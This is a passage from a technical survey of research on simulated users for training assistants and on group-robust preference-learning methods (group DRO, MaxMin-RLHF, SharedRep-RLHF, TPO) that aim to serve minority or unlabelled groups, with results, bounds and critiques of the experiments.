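The gap in success grew with age, from 8 points to 19, although the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. The simulated customer was a worse stand-in for AAVE speakers at every age, but the difference in calibration error was largest in the middle group. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error for Indian participants was also 18.9. The researchers removed identity cues from the instructions and compared every group with the same simulated customer. They did not test a model told to play a specific kind of person, such as a 60-year-old AAVE speaker.

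Giving the model a persona may not fix the mismatch. In a small first attempt, Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt to correct the differences they had found and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more like people's, but an overall index of similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that in every model tested, different simulated users were too similar to each other relative to how much each one varied from one occasion to the next. If two personas behave almost identically, sampling one more often than the other changes little.

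Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured the range of behaviour directly in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, had 24 simulators pursue the same goals, and sorted the users' behaviour into 500 clusters. They computed a divergence that is zero when each cluster is as common in one group of users as in the other. Two matched sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, and the closest one on writing had trained on overlapping data.

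The simulators omitted some things that real users do and did other things that real users rarely do. The omissions limit what resampling can achieve, because reweighting can't add behaviour that the simulator never produces. A mix of two simulators with different gaps matched real users more closely than either did alone, so a developer could start by using more than one.

### What the choice of simulator does to the assistant

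Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with 283 people. Each person worked on a piece of writing for at least five rounds and chose between two assistants' replies in each round. The assistant trained with an ordinary model role-playing the user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, so people had no detectable preference for it. An assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real people's messages from WildChat won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained by role-play.

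Tests with the original role-playing partner would have hidden this failure. In those tests, training raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator, the same assistant scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5.

Personas helped, but less than fine-tuning the simulator on real messages did. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real conversations, the assistant trained with basic role-play beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Adding personas raised this to 61.3%, and the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 68.4%. A larger role-playing model made no significant difference, whereas a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the figure to 75.0%. The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing. It made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends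 more on finding a correct answer than on understanding the user.

Personas may work better when real conversations shape them. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used a program that repeatedly rewrites its own instructions for generating personas, starting from users who are terse, skeptical, frustrated or ambiguous. The program keeps versions that produce conversations similar to real ones on 19 features and that together cover the range of real users. Training agents with these personas raised task success with live users by 23% over the default. The personas change how a customer talks but not the task. Like the cooking partners in the previous section, they therefore provide evidence about unusual behavior more than unusual goals.

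A simulator fine-tuned on real messages can be among the best in one domain and well below the best in another. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, was among the closest to real users in Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations. In customer service, it scored 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' similarity index, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

### Extra weight multiplies the simulator's errors

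Suppose training gives persona $g$ a share $q_g$ of the conversations. Let $u_g$ be the change to the assistant that real users of that kind would call for, and $e_g$ the error that comes from misrepresenting them. The average update is then

$$\sum_g q_g\,(u_g + e_g) = \sum_g q_g\,u_g + \sum_g q_g\,e_g$$

Raising a persona's share from 1% to 20% multiplies both its useful signal and its error by 20. Running more conversations averages out random noise but not the systematic error $e_g$, because the simulator makes the same mistake each time.

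Giving simulated rare users more weight in training helps when the simulator gets most of what matters about them right, and does harm when its errors outweigh the useful signal. For example, a simulator might play every blind user as someone who wants long descriptions of pictures, when many mainly want answers without tables. This stereotype has little influence if simulated blind users make up 1% of training, but at 20% the assistant may learn to give blind users long descriptions they don't want and still give them tables.

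The simulator also affects which cases look neglected, which is a problem for methods that choose weights from simulated results. In the American part of *Lost in Simulation*, the agent's success rate with the simulated customer was 0% on the hardest tasks and 60% on a moderately difficult set. With people, the rates were 30.8% and 39.0%. A sampler that favours failures would concentrate on the hardest tasks because of the 60-point gap in simulation, although the gap with people was only 8 points. Some of the mismatch is chance, since the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs each, and a task with a true success rate of 10% fails all five about 59% of the time.

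Conversely, if simulated users from a neglected group are too cooperative, the assistant will appear to serve that group well, and the sampler will reduce the group's weight.

Scoring errors also misdirect the sampler. τ-bench checks whether the final database matches a required state. Zhou and colleagues found that people judged 70.6% of conversations that failed this check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. A method that uses this check to search for failures would often select conversations that had satisfied the customer.

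Fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations should reduce $e_g$, but probably least for rare users, because the simulator is also trained for average performance. More conversations from those users would help both the simulator and the assistant. None of these studies gave a rare persona extra weight and then tested the assistant with real people of that kind, so they don't show whether resampling works here.

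### What a thousand personas add

Adding more personas is another way to reach unusual users without choosing whom to favour. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant that offers help, such as reminders, without being asked. They drew 1,000 adult personas from a dataset built to match US census statistics. GPT-4.1 then role-played each persona over a week of activities, reacting to the assistant's offers and explaining what the person would have preferred. This produced about 100,000 examples for supervised training.

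Xuan and colleagues compared training on 10, 100 and 1,000 personas, with 100 activities per persona. Increasing the number from 10 to 100 brought most of the improvement, especially in the timing of offers and the overall quality of interactions. Going from 100 to 1,000 brought no overall gain, and both of those measures fell slightly. They suggest that the additional personas mostly repeated preferences the assistant had already seen.

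The number of examples grew with the number of personas, so part of the early gain may come from having more data. The later plateau is also weak evidence about rare users. A type of person who makes up 0.1% of the population has about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 random personas and a 63% chance among 1,000, but average scores would barely reflect the difference.

GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences for personas whose backgrounds came from census data. When GPT-4.1 played the users in testing, the assistant's decision about whether to interrupt matched the user's wishes 87.5% of the time. This fell to 54.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40.4% with Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that the assistant had partly learned GPT-4.1's portrayal of what people want. In a separate test, 34 people preferred the complete personalized system's response to an untailored one in 62% of comparisons, but the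 test did not vary the number of training personas.

### Group DRO over mathematics problems

Group DRO has worked in reinforcement learning for language models on a task that needs no simulated user. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, applied it to mathematics problems grouped by difficulty. They started from group relative policy optimization, where "group" means several answers to the same problem. The model writes $n$ answers, here four, and a program gives each a reward $r_j$ of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The model learns from each answer's advantage,

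$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Their first method sorts problems into ten bins by how often the model has recently found a correct answer within eight tries. It keeps a moving average $S_b$ of the mean loss in each bin and multiplies that bin's advantages by $e^{\eta S_b}$, up to a cap. This resembles the exponential update in ordinary group DRO, but problems change bins as the model improves. In practice, the weights at first favoured problems the model sometimes solved over those it always failed.

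The second method keeps the weights equal and varies the number of answers, from 2 to 12 per problem with an average of 4. If the learning signal in bin $b$ has variance $v_b/n_b$ when the model writes $n_b$ answers, the best allocation of a fixed total makes $n_b$ proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. A bin with four times the variance therefore gets twice as many answers per problem.

Panaganti and colleagues tested models of three sizes. The first method raised the share of test problems solved within eight tries from 50.7% to 55.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the 4-billion model and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the 8-billion model. The second method gave similar gains. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. In a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark, the first method raised first-try accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%, while a version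 of group DRO with fixed classes reached 37.7%.

Neither method needed more answers on average, but both slowed training, partly because they added bookkeeping to the stage that computes advantages. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that stage took 0.355 seconds per training step with the first method and 0.446 with the second, up from 0.043.

Human goals are a harder case, partly because nobody can check the result as reliably as the answer to a mathematics problem. If a mathematics problem is beyond the model, all four answers are wrong and every advantage is zero, so extra weight has no effect on training. Judges' scores can produce nonzero advantages even when the replies are equally good. Suppose four such replies receive 5.5, 6, 6 and 6.5 because the judges are inconsistent. The formula turns these scores into advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The nonzero advantages are larger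 than the ±1 that two correct and two wrong answers would produce, and extra weight amplifies this noise further.

The goal of a mathematics problem is also explicit. More training on hard geometry doesn't make a model mistake algebra questions for geometry, whereas more training on a rare goal can make an assistant read that goal into ordinary requests.

Difficulty bins need no information about people, because they come from the model's record of right and wrong answers. A developer could sort conversations by judged success in the same way, but a rare goal would share a bin with common requests that are equally hard. If the simulated user was too easily satisfied, the rare goal would end up in a bin of easy requests.

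## Protecting minority groups when learning from preferences

Training on real people's choices avoids the errors of a simulated user, but a model trained on pooled choices mostly learns what the majority wants. If a developer knows which group made each choice, two methods can give small groups more influence. Group-robust preference optimization applies group DRO to the loss that trains the policy. MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the policy to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards.

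### Group DRO on a preference loss

Ramesh and colleagues add the person's group to the prompt, as a number or a description, and minimize the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\pi \max_{g} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; \mathcal{D}_g)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$. Because the policy receives the group as input, it can learn to answer the same question differently for different groups. Making the reward-learning step robust gives this loss, and making the policy step robust instead provably gives the same one.

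Suppose there are $N$ comparisons, of which $N_g$ come from group $g$. Each training step does the following:

1. It draws a group with probability $N_g/N$, and then one comparison from that group.
2. It multiplies the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell N/N_g}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that comparison and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.
3. It adjusts the policy to reduce $\ell$, scaling the adjustment by the group's new weight and by $N/N_g$.

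The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for how rarely a small group is sampled. A group with 10% of the data appears in one step out of ten and counts ten times as much when it does. On average, group size cancels out and only the loss matters, as in ordinary group DRO. But a small group influences training in rare, large jumps. A group with 0.1% of the data appears once in a thousand steps, with a factor of 1,000.

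This slows the guaranteed rate of progress. Ramesh and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps, the expected worst-group loss is above the best achievable by at most

$$2\sqrt{10 \cdot \frac{N}{N_{\min}} \cdot \frac{B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + K B_\ell^2 \ln K}{T}}$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, $K$ is the number of groups, and the three $B$ terms are limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. If the smallest group's share falls from 20% to 0.1%, the same guarantee requires 200 times as many steps. Drawing every group equally often would replace $N/N_{\min}$ with $K$. With five groups, the smallest of them at 0.1%, that changes a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 5. Ramesh and colleagues nevertheless present the proportional version as their main algorithm because it was the most numerically stable.

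The proof requires a convex loss. The loss is convex when training adjusts only the last layer of a language model, but not when it adjusts the whole network, so the guarantee, like that of the original group DRO, doesn't cover the way developers usually train large models.

The experiments also use a variant with a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). Each recorded comparison has one winner, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The IPO loss is smallest at a fixed gap between winner and loser, which is meant to limit overfitting.

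### Unequal sizes and unequal difficulty

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial problem with two groups, eight possible actions and 300 comparisons. They compared it with average-case training and with inverse-frequency reweighting, and measured the worst group's loss and regret. They made one group harder by changing which pairs of actions its members compared, since people's choices reveal less when the two actions are nearly equally good. Averaged over 20 runs, the three cases came out as follows:

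- **Unequal sizes.** With the groups split 80 to 20, the group-robust method did better than reweighting, but only slightly, because reweighting already corrects for size.
- **Unequal difficulty.** With groups of the same size, reweighting gives every comparison the same weight, so it is identical to average-case training. The group-robust method did better than both.
- **Both.** The group-robust method did much better than reweighting, which did nothing about the difference in difficulty.

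In this version of the problem, both groups assign the same reward to every action, because the formulas swap the features and their weights between the groups. The groups compete only because the learner has to use one set of four weights for both.

An appendix reports more mixed results for a variant that keeps the features the same, so that the groups really do want different things. When the groups differed only in size, robust IPO exactly matched reweighting. When difficulty differed, robust IPO overfitted and had higher worst-group regret than ordinary IPO. Robust DPO still had the lowest worst-group regret. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

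### Opinions from five countries

For their language-model test, Ramesh and colleagues used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions that includes the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used 712 items from Japan, 572 from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India and 309 from China. They first trained the model to give each country's most popular answer. They then created comparisons in which that answer was preferred to another chosen at random, and trained the model further with either ordinary or group-robust IPO.

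Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group, and the losses for the five countries were closer together. It gave more weight to groups 2 and 5, where the model was already doing worst before the comparisons began.

None of these groups is rare, since even the smallest, China, supplied 12% of the data. If the group numbers follow the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries, the two worst-served groups were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had more data than any other country. Ramesh and colleagues did not test reweighting by size, but it would have lowered Japan's total weight from 28% to 20%, which would presumably have shifted training away from one of the two groups that needed it. The result is therefore decent evidence that weights based on loss can find groups that weights based on size would miss, but it provides no evidence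 about small groups.

The task was also easier than an assistant's usual one in two ways. Each prompt named the country, so the model never had to work out whom it was serving. Treating the most popular answer as the winner also removed disagreement within each country. If 55% of Nigerians choose one answer and 45% another, the training data contain only the first answer, so a model can score well for Nigeria without serving nearly half of Nigerians well.

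Removing that disagreement also made the losses easier to compare. With real individual choices, the lowest loss DPO can reach on new comparisons is about 0.20 for a group whose members agree 95% of the time and about 0.67 for one whose members agree 60% of the time. Group DRO would therefore give more weight to the divided group.

The measurements are probably noisy as well, because only a tenth of the items were used for testing, or about 57 questions for Egypt and 71 for Japan. If the true accuracy on Egyptian questions were 80%, the standard error with 57 questions would be about 5 percentage points.

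### One reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from the egalitarian principle that a society should maximize the utility of its worst-off members. They fit a reward model $r_u$ to each group $u$, after a clustering step if nobody has recorded the groups, and then solve

$$\max_\pi \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

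In each round, the training program finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Unlike group-robust preference optimization, this objective produces a policy that does not take the user's group as input. When groups want different things, the policy has to compromise, like the robot that makes a mixed batch of paperclips and staples. A policy with that input could give each group what it prefers.

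### How far a single reward model must be from a group

Chakraborty and colleagues justify separate reward models with a lower bound on how badly a single one must fit a group. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that a single model learns from everyone's choices with unlimited data, and $\phi_u^*$ the weights that describe group $u$ alone. Then

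$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the data and $D$ is the largest possible length of a feature vector. The remaining term, $\epsilon$, measures how unusual the group's preferences are. It depends on the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ between two groups' choice probabilities, which is 0 when they choose identically:

$$\epsilon = \mathrm{TV}(u, j) - \max_{k \ne u} \mathrm{TV}(k, j)$$

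where $j$ is some other group that serves as a point of comparison.

The single model averages the groups' choice probabilities in proportion to their shares, so a small group's own probabilities can be far from what the model learns. Choice probabilities can change by at most $4D$ times the change in the weights, so any such gap in probabilities implies a gap in the weights too.

With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them. If that distance is 0.6 and $D$ is 1, the mismatch is at least 0.135 for a group with 10% of the data, which is nine times the lower bound of 0.015 for the group with the other 90%.

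With three or more groups, the bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is positive, which requires group $u$ to be farther from $j$ than every other group is. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that one group is farther away than all the others, and they call that group the minority whatever its size. This assumption easily fails, for example when 80% of people form a majority, two minorities have 10% each, and all three groups are at a distance of 0.5 from one another. Then $\epsilon$ and the bound are zero for every group, even though the single model misrepresents both minorities. Splitting one minority into two halves with identical preferences also reduces $\epsilon$ for each half to zero or below, although nobody's preferences have changed.

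So when there are two groups, or when one group stands apart from all the rest, the bound supports the claim that a single reward model fails a small group with different preferences. It doesn't cover a population with many different rare goals. The proof also assumes that a single reward model can reproduce the pooled choice probabilities exactly, which is usually impossible when the groups' choices follow different Bradley–Terry models. The Borda count result of Siththaranjan and colleagues doesn't need that assumption, so it is a stronger reason to expect a single model to neglect minorities.

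### MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

In their smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews. A simulated majority, which supplied 80% of the comparisons, preferred positive reviews of any length. A simulated minority, which supplied the other 20%, preferred short reviews, whether positive or not. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

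This shows that the method can find a response that suits both groups when one exists, but not what happens when the groups want incompatible things, because neither group has to give anything up to get a short positive review.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues trained models on a single reward with the two groups mixed in ratios from 1:1 to 10:1, and trained MaxMin-RLHF on groups of equal size. GPT-4 then judged how often each model answered 50 test prompts better than the original Tulu2-7B did. The table gives the results as percentages. The first group listed in each pair is the majority in the uneven mixes. The reward model's accuracy is for the first pair of groups.

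| Training | Accuracy of the single reward model | Win rate, pair 1 | Win rate, pair 2 | Win rate, pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8 / 70.4 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8 / 48.8 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4 / 45.2 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6 / 42.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
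| MaxMin-RLHF, 1:1 | – | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

Once one group was twice the size of the other, a single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices slightly less accurately than a coin toss would. At a ratio of 10:1, the trained model served the minority worse than the model it started from in all three pairs.

The results for MaxMin-RLHF are harder to interpret because its training groups were equal in size. The experiment therefore did not test it with a minority, and comparing it with the 10:1 models mixes the effect of the method with the effect of balanced data. Compared with the single-reward model trained on the same 1:1 balance, MaxMin-RLHF had higher win rates for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points and by about 3 on average. The consistent direction is encouraging, but each win rate is based on 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points.

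### What happens when the minority shrinks

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities and compared MaxMin-RLHF with a policy trained on the true rewards. As the minority shrank, MaxMin-RLHF's responses scored worse for the minority and fell well short of the other policy's. The minority came close to parity with the majority only once it made up about 20% of the data, the share used in the original GPT-2 experiment.

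MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone. With $N_u$ comparisons and $d$ features, the upper bound on the error in the estimated reward is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/N_u}$, so a group with a hundredth as many comparisons as another has a bound about ten times as large. The max-min step can identify the minority as the worst-off group and then train the policy on a poor estimate of what the minority wants.

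Mukherjee and colleagues address this by letting groups share what they have in common. They describe group $u$'s reward weights as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

where the columns of $B$ represent a small number of traits, such as a liking for clear structure, and $w_u$ records how much group $u$ cares about each. Everyone's comparisons help to estimate $B$. If there are 1,000 features and five traits, a small group's own comparisons then mainly have to determine five numbers instead of 1,000. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue, this method served minorities better than MaxMin-RLHF, especially small ones, with gains in win rate of up to 20%.

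Sharing should help most when a minority has an unusual combination of common preferences. The blind man who wants no tables still wants accurate and relevant answers, and a model can learn most of that from other people. Sharing should help less with a preference that nobody else has, because the model would have to learn it from the group's few comparisons. This includes disliking what everyone else likes, which needs a separate trait because the entries of $w_u$ cannot be negative.

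### Tri-level robust DPO

The small groups in preference data raise the same worry as the photographs of blond men without glasses: a few examples may not be representative. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, extend group-robust preference optimization to deal with this. Their method, tri-level distributionally robust preference optimization, prepares the model for three kinds of change between training and use:

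- **Different proportions of groups.** Training shifts weight to the worst group, but only within a set distance of the groups' shares in the data. At the largest distance they considered, 0.2, a group with 3% of the data can receive at most 23% of the weight.
- **Different prompts.** Training moves the model's internal representation of each prompt a short way in the direction that increases the loss, much as Jo and colleagues did with images.
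- **Different preferences.** Training assumes that a fraction $\rho$ of choices might have gone the other way. The best gap in reward between winner and loser is then $\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or about 2.9 when $\rho$ is 5%, while ordinary DPO would widen the gap without limit.

They prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic terms, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples in the smallest group. Halving this bound takes about 16 times as many examples from that group. The proof again covers only models in which training adjusts the last layer.

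In the main experiment, an algorithm sorted short texts about emotions into six groups by similarity. The groups made up 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3% of the training data, but the test data contained equal numbers from each. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, ranked the two responses correctly.

| Protection used in training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
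|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 81.8 | 76.2 |
| Group weights only | 83.0 | 76.8 |
| Changed prompts only | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Changed preferences only | 82.8 | 78.0 |
| All three | 84.6 | 81.7 |

The version with group weights alone, which includes the method of Ramesh and colleagues as a special case, raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points. On a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, worst-group accuracy was 83.4% with both DPO and group weights. On Qwen, varying the prompts helped the worst group much more than group weights did, which suggests that the small groups' examples were too narrow and that giving them more weight could not fix this.

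The test may understate how well group weights work, though. Jian and Yang chose each method's settings by average accuracy on validation data with the same skewed proportions as the training data. In Idrissi and colleagues' image and text classification experiments, choosing models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered group DRO's accuracy on the worst group by about 15 points.

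The groups also differed in the topic of their texts but not in what anyone wanted. One formula generated every preference in training, with 80% of the score for expressing fear and 20% for expressing anger. The smallest group, at 3%, was closer to rare than any group of known size in the other experiments, but it represented a small topic rather than a minority of people.

### Other ways to treat groups fairly

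*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) constrains the training of the reward model so that it is about equally likely to rank two responses correctly for every demographic group. It doesn't put extra weight on the worst group. A developer could satisfy such a constraint by making the model worse for the majority, which would not improve the max-min objective.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each response's reward during training with other rewards from the same preference group. Suppose responses for majority users score between 7 and 9 and responses for minority users between 3 and 5. If all responses were compared with a common average, even the minority's best response would fall below it, and training would discourage that response. A score of 5 is good when compared with the minority's own average of 4. This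 corrects for differences in scale between groups, but it doesn't make a small group's comparisons more frequent or its reward model more accurate.

### Testing with real minorities

The evidence that group DRO also works for learning from preferences is strongest for groups that are labelled, fairly large and neglected because their preferences are hard to learn, and it is weak for rare groups. Ramesh, Chakraborty, Jian and their colleagues used human opinions only in the experiments on national survey results, where the smallest group had 12% of the data. None of the three teams trained an assistant on a small group's own comparisons and then asked members of that group to judge it.

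Even a successful test would cover only rare goals that go with a group, and not one-off goals such as the programmer's deliberate bug.

A better test could use PRISM, a public collection of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models, which records the participants' demographic and cultural backgrounds (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). *PEBS* (2026) used 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 of these people, or about 19 each. It set aside 278 people for testing, and a standard reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of their choices.

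These numbers limit how small a group researchers could study. A group with 10% of the people would have about 28 members and 540 comparisons in that test set, enough to measure accuracy with a standard error of about 2 points. A group with 1% would have about three members and 54 comparisons, which would give a standard error of 6.5 points. Both standard errors are optimistic because they treat one person's choices as independent of each other.

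Reporting only the worst group's accuracy makes the noise more misleading. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompt optimization, finds that the number of significant worst-group gains depends on the number of groups and on which test examples researchers draw. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for every group and each group has 50 test comparisons. Chance alone would lower the worst measured accuracy to about 73% on average with five groups and about 69% with 20. Worst-group accuracy can also understate a real improvement. If training raises a minority group's accuracy from 60% to 75% while another group stays at 65%, worst-group accuracy rises by only 5 points.

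A convincing test would therefore name the minority in advance, report its results separately, and include reweighting as a baseline. PRISM is large enough for such a test on a group of about 10%. For a group of 1%, researchers would have to recruit more members of that group, and the extra comparisons might help it more than any change to the training objective.

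## When the groups are not labelled

The methods that protect minorities in preference learning require a label showing which group each comparison came from, and so does any test of whether those methods worked. Developers often don't have these labels. Few datasets record whether an annotator uses a screen reader, and developers are unlikely to think of recording whether a programmer is preparing to teach a class.

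### How much is missing

In the easiest case, only the training data lacks labels. A company might interview 500 people, learn which of them use screen readers, and use their answers to check models that it trained on a million anonymous comparisons. In a harder case, the company suspects that screen reader users get poor answers but can't identify them in any of its data, so it can't tell whether a change to training helped them. In other cases, no one has thought of the group, so no one can collect labels for it. Most one-off goals, such as the programmer's deliberate bug, are in this last category.

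Most of the research that promises robustness "without group labels" deals with the easiest case.

### Looking for groups among a model's errors

Methods for classification start from the fact that a model usually does badly on the groups it neglects. A developer who can guess how small a neglected group might be can minimize the average loss on the worst-served fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, whichever they are:

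$$L_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{|S| = \alpha n} \; \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i \in S} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $S$ can be any set of $\alpha n$ of the $n$ examples, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $i$. Any group that makes up at least $\alpha$ of the data has an average loss of at most $L_\alpha$. Lowering $L_\alpha$ therefore lowers an upper bound on the average loss of every such group, including groups nobody has thought of.

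*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses a smoother version with the same kind of guarantee. The method is meant to prevent a feedback loop in which badly served users leave, so the next round of data contains fewer of them and average-case training neglects them even more. In a text autocomplete task, it made minority users more satisfied.

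In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary model briefly, list the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a new model that gives those examples many times the usual weight. On the CelebA photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%, compared with 64.4% for a model trained with a worst-fraction loss.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) searches for a split of the data that exposes a model's shortcut. For example, a model that calls any bird on water a waterbird is nearly always right when the background matches the bird and usually wrong when it doesn't. The method looks for the split that makes this inconsistency as large as possible, then passes the two sets to an algorithm that needs group labels. It beat ordinary training on the worst group of Waterbirds. On a set of coloured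 digits, where colour is a misleading clue, it even beat methods that used hand-made groups.

By 2025 the best methods of this kind nearly matched group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracies, in percent, from the comparison by Jo and colleagues.

| How the method gets its groups | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (average-case training) | 3.4 | 62.6 | 47.7 |
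| Errors of a first model (training twice) | 67.3 | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| Comparison with a reference dataset | 72.2 | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| Predictions based on a small labelled set | 71.1 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Labels on every training example (group DRO) | 73.1 | 90.6 | 89.3 |

A developer who can label a small set gives up little by leaving the rest unlabelled, but does need that small set for tuning. Jo and colleagues chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data, and Liu and colleagues tuned their method the same way. Idrissi and colleagues found that much of the protection comes from this tuning. It can't be done without any labels, and it favours other groups if nobody has thought of the neglected one.

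These methods also fail to distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 examples involve a rare goal and that annotators mislabelled another 300. A model that has learned the common cases gives the true answer a probability of 99%, so its loss on each mislabelled example is about 4.6. On the rare examples, it gives each of two answers a probability of about 50%, so its loss is about 0.7. The worst 1% of examples are all mislabelled, and a worst-fraction loss trains the model to reproduce annotators' mistakes. Training twice does slightly better, because the first model's errors include about 50 of the rare examples along with the 300 mislabelled ones.

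Preference data make this confusion worse because they include no correct answer to check a choice against. In the Reddit judgments that Dong and colleagues studied, the busiest annotators each went against the majority 13–19% of the time. A minority of 1% can account for at most one percentage point of that, so a list of the model's errors would be mostly ordinary disagreement.

### Clustering annotators by their choices

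If the data record which choices came from the same person, those choices can take the place of a label. The MaxMin-RLHF method of Chakraborty and colleagues uses a form of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model with hidden categories. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with that many reward models. The program then alternates between two steps:

1. For each annotator, it works out how probable each reward model makes that person's choices, by multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all their comparisons. It assigns the person to the reward model with the highest product.
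2. It retrains each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it.

The procedure stops when the models have converged. One choice is weak evidence of which group a person belongs to, but the evidence adds up quickly. If one reward model gives each of a person's choices a probability of 0.8 and another gives each 0.6, the first gives ten choices together about 18 times the probability that the second does.

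Chakraborty and colleagues tested the clustering on 60 users simulated by GPT-4, half with one set of preferences and half with a contrasting set. After four rounds, the program had put every user in the right group.

That is an easy test, because the groups were equal in size and the program was given the number of groups. If 1% of people had an unusual preference, a sample of 60 would have only a 45% chance of including one of them. Even in a larger sample, a program that sorts people into two groups would probably miss the rare one, because splitting the other 99% along a common disagreement, such as whether answers should be long or short, would account for far more of their choices. Sorting people into many more groups might isolate the rare group, but there would be little data to train that group's reward model. In the set of 1,391 real people described earlier, a 1% group would have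 about 14 members and 270 comparisons.

Clustering also assumes that a person has the same preferences from one request to the next, so it can't find one-off goals.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their Borda-count theorem, needs neither groups nor identities. Instead of one score for each response, the reward model predicts a range of scores that different people might give it. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that people choose response $a$ over $b$ is

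$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, which allows for a response that some people love and others hate. Both train by making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

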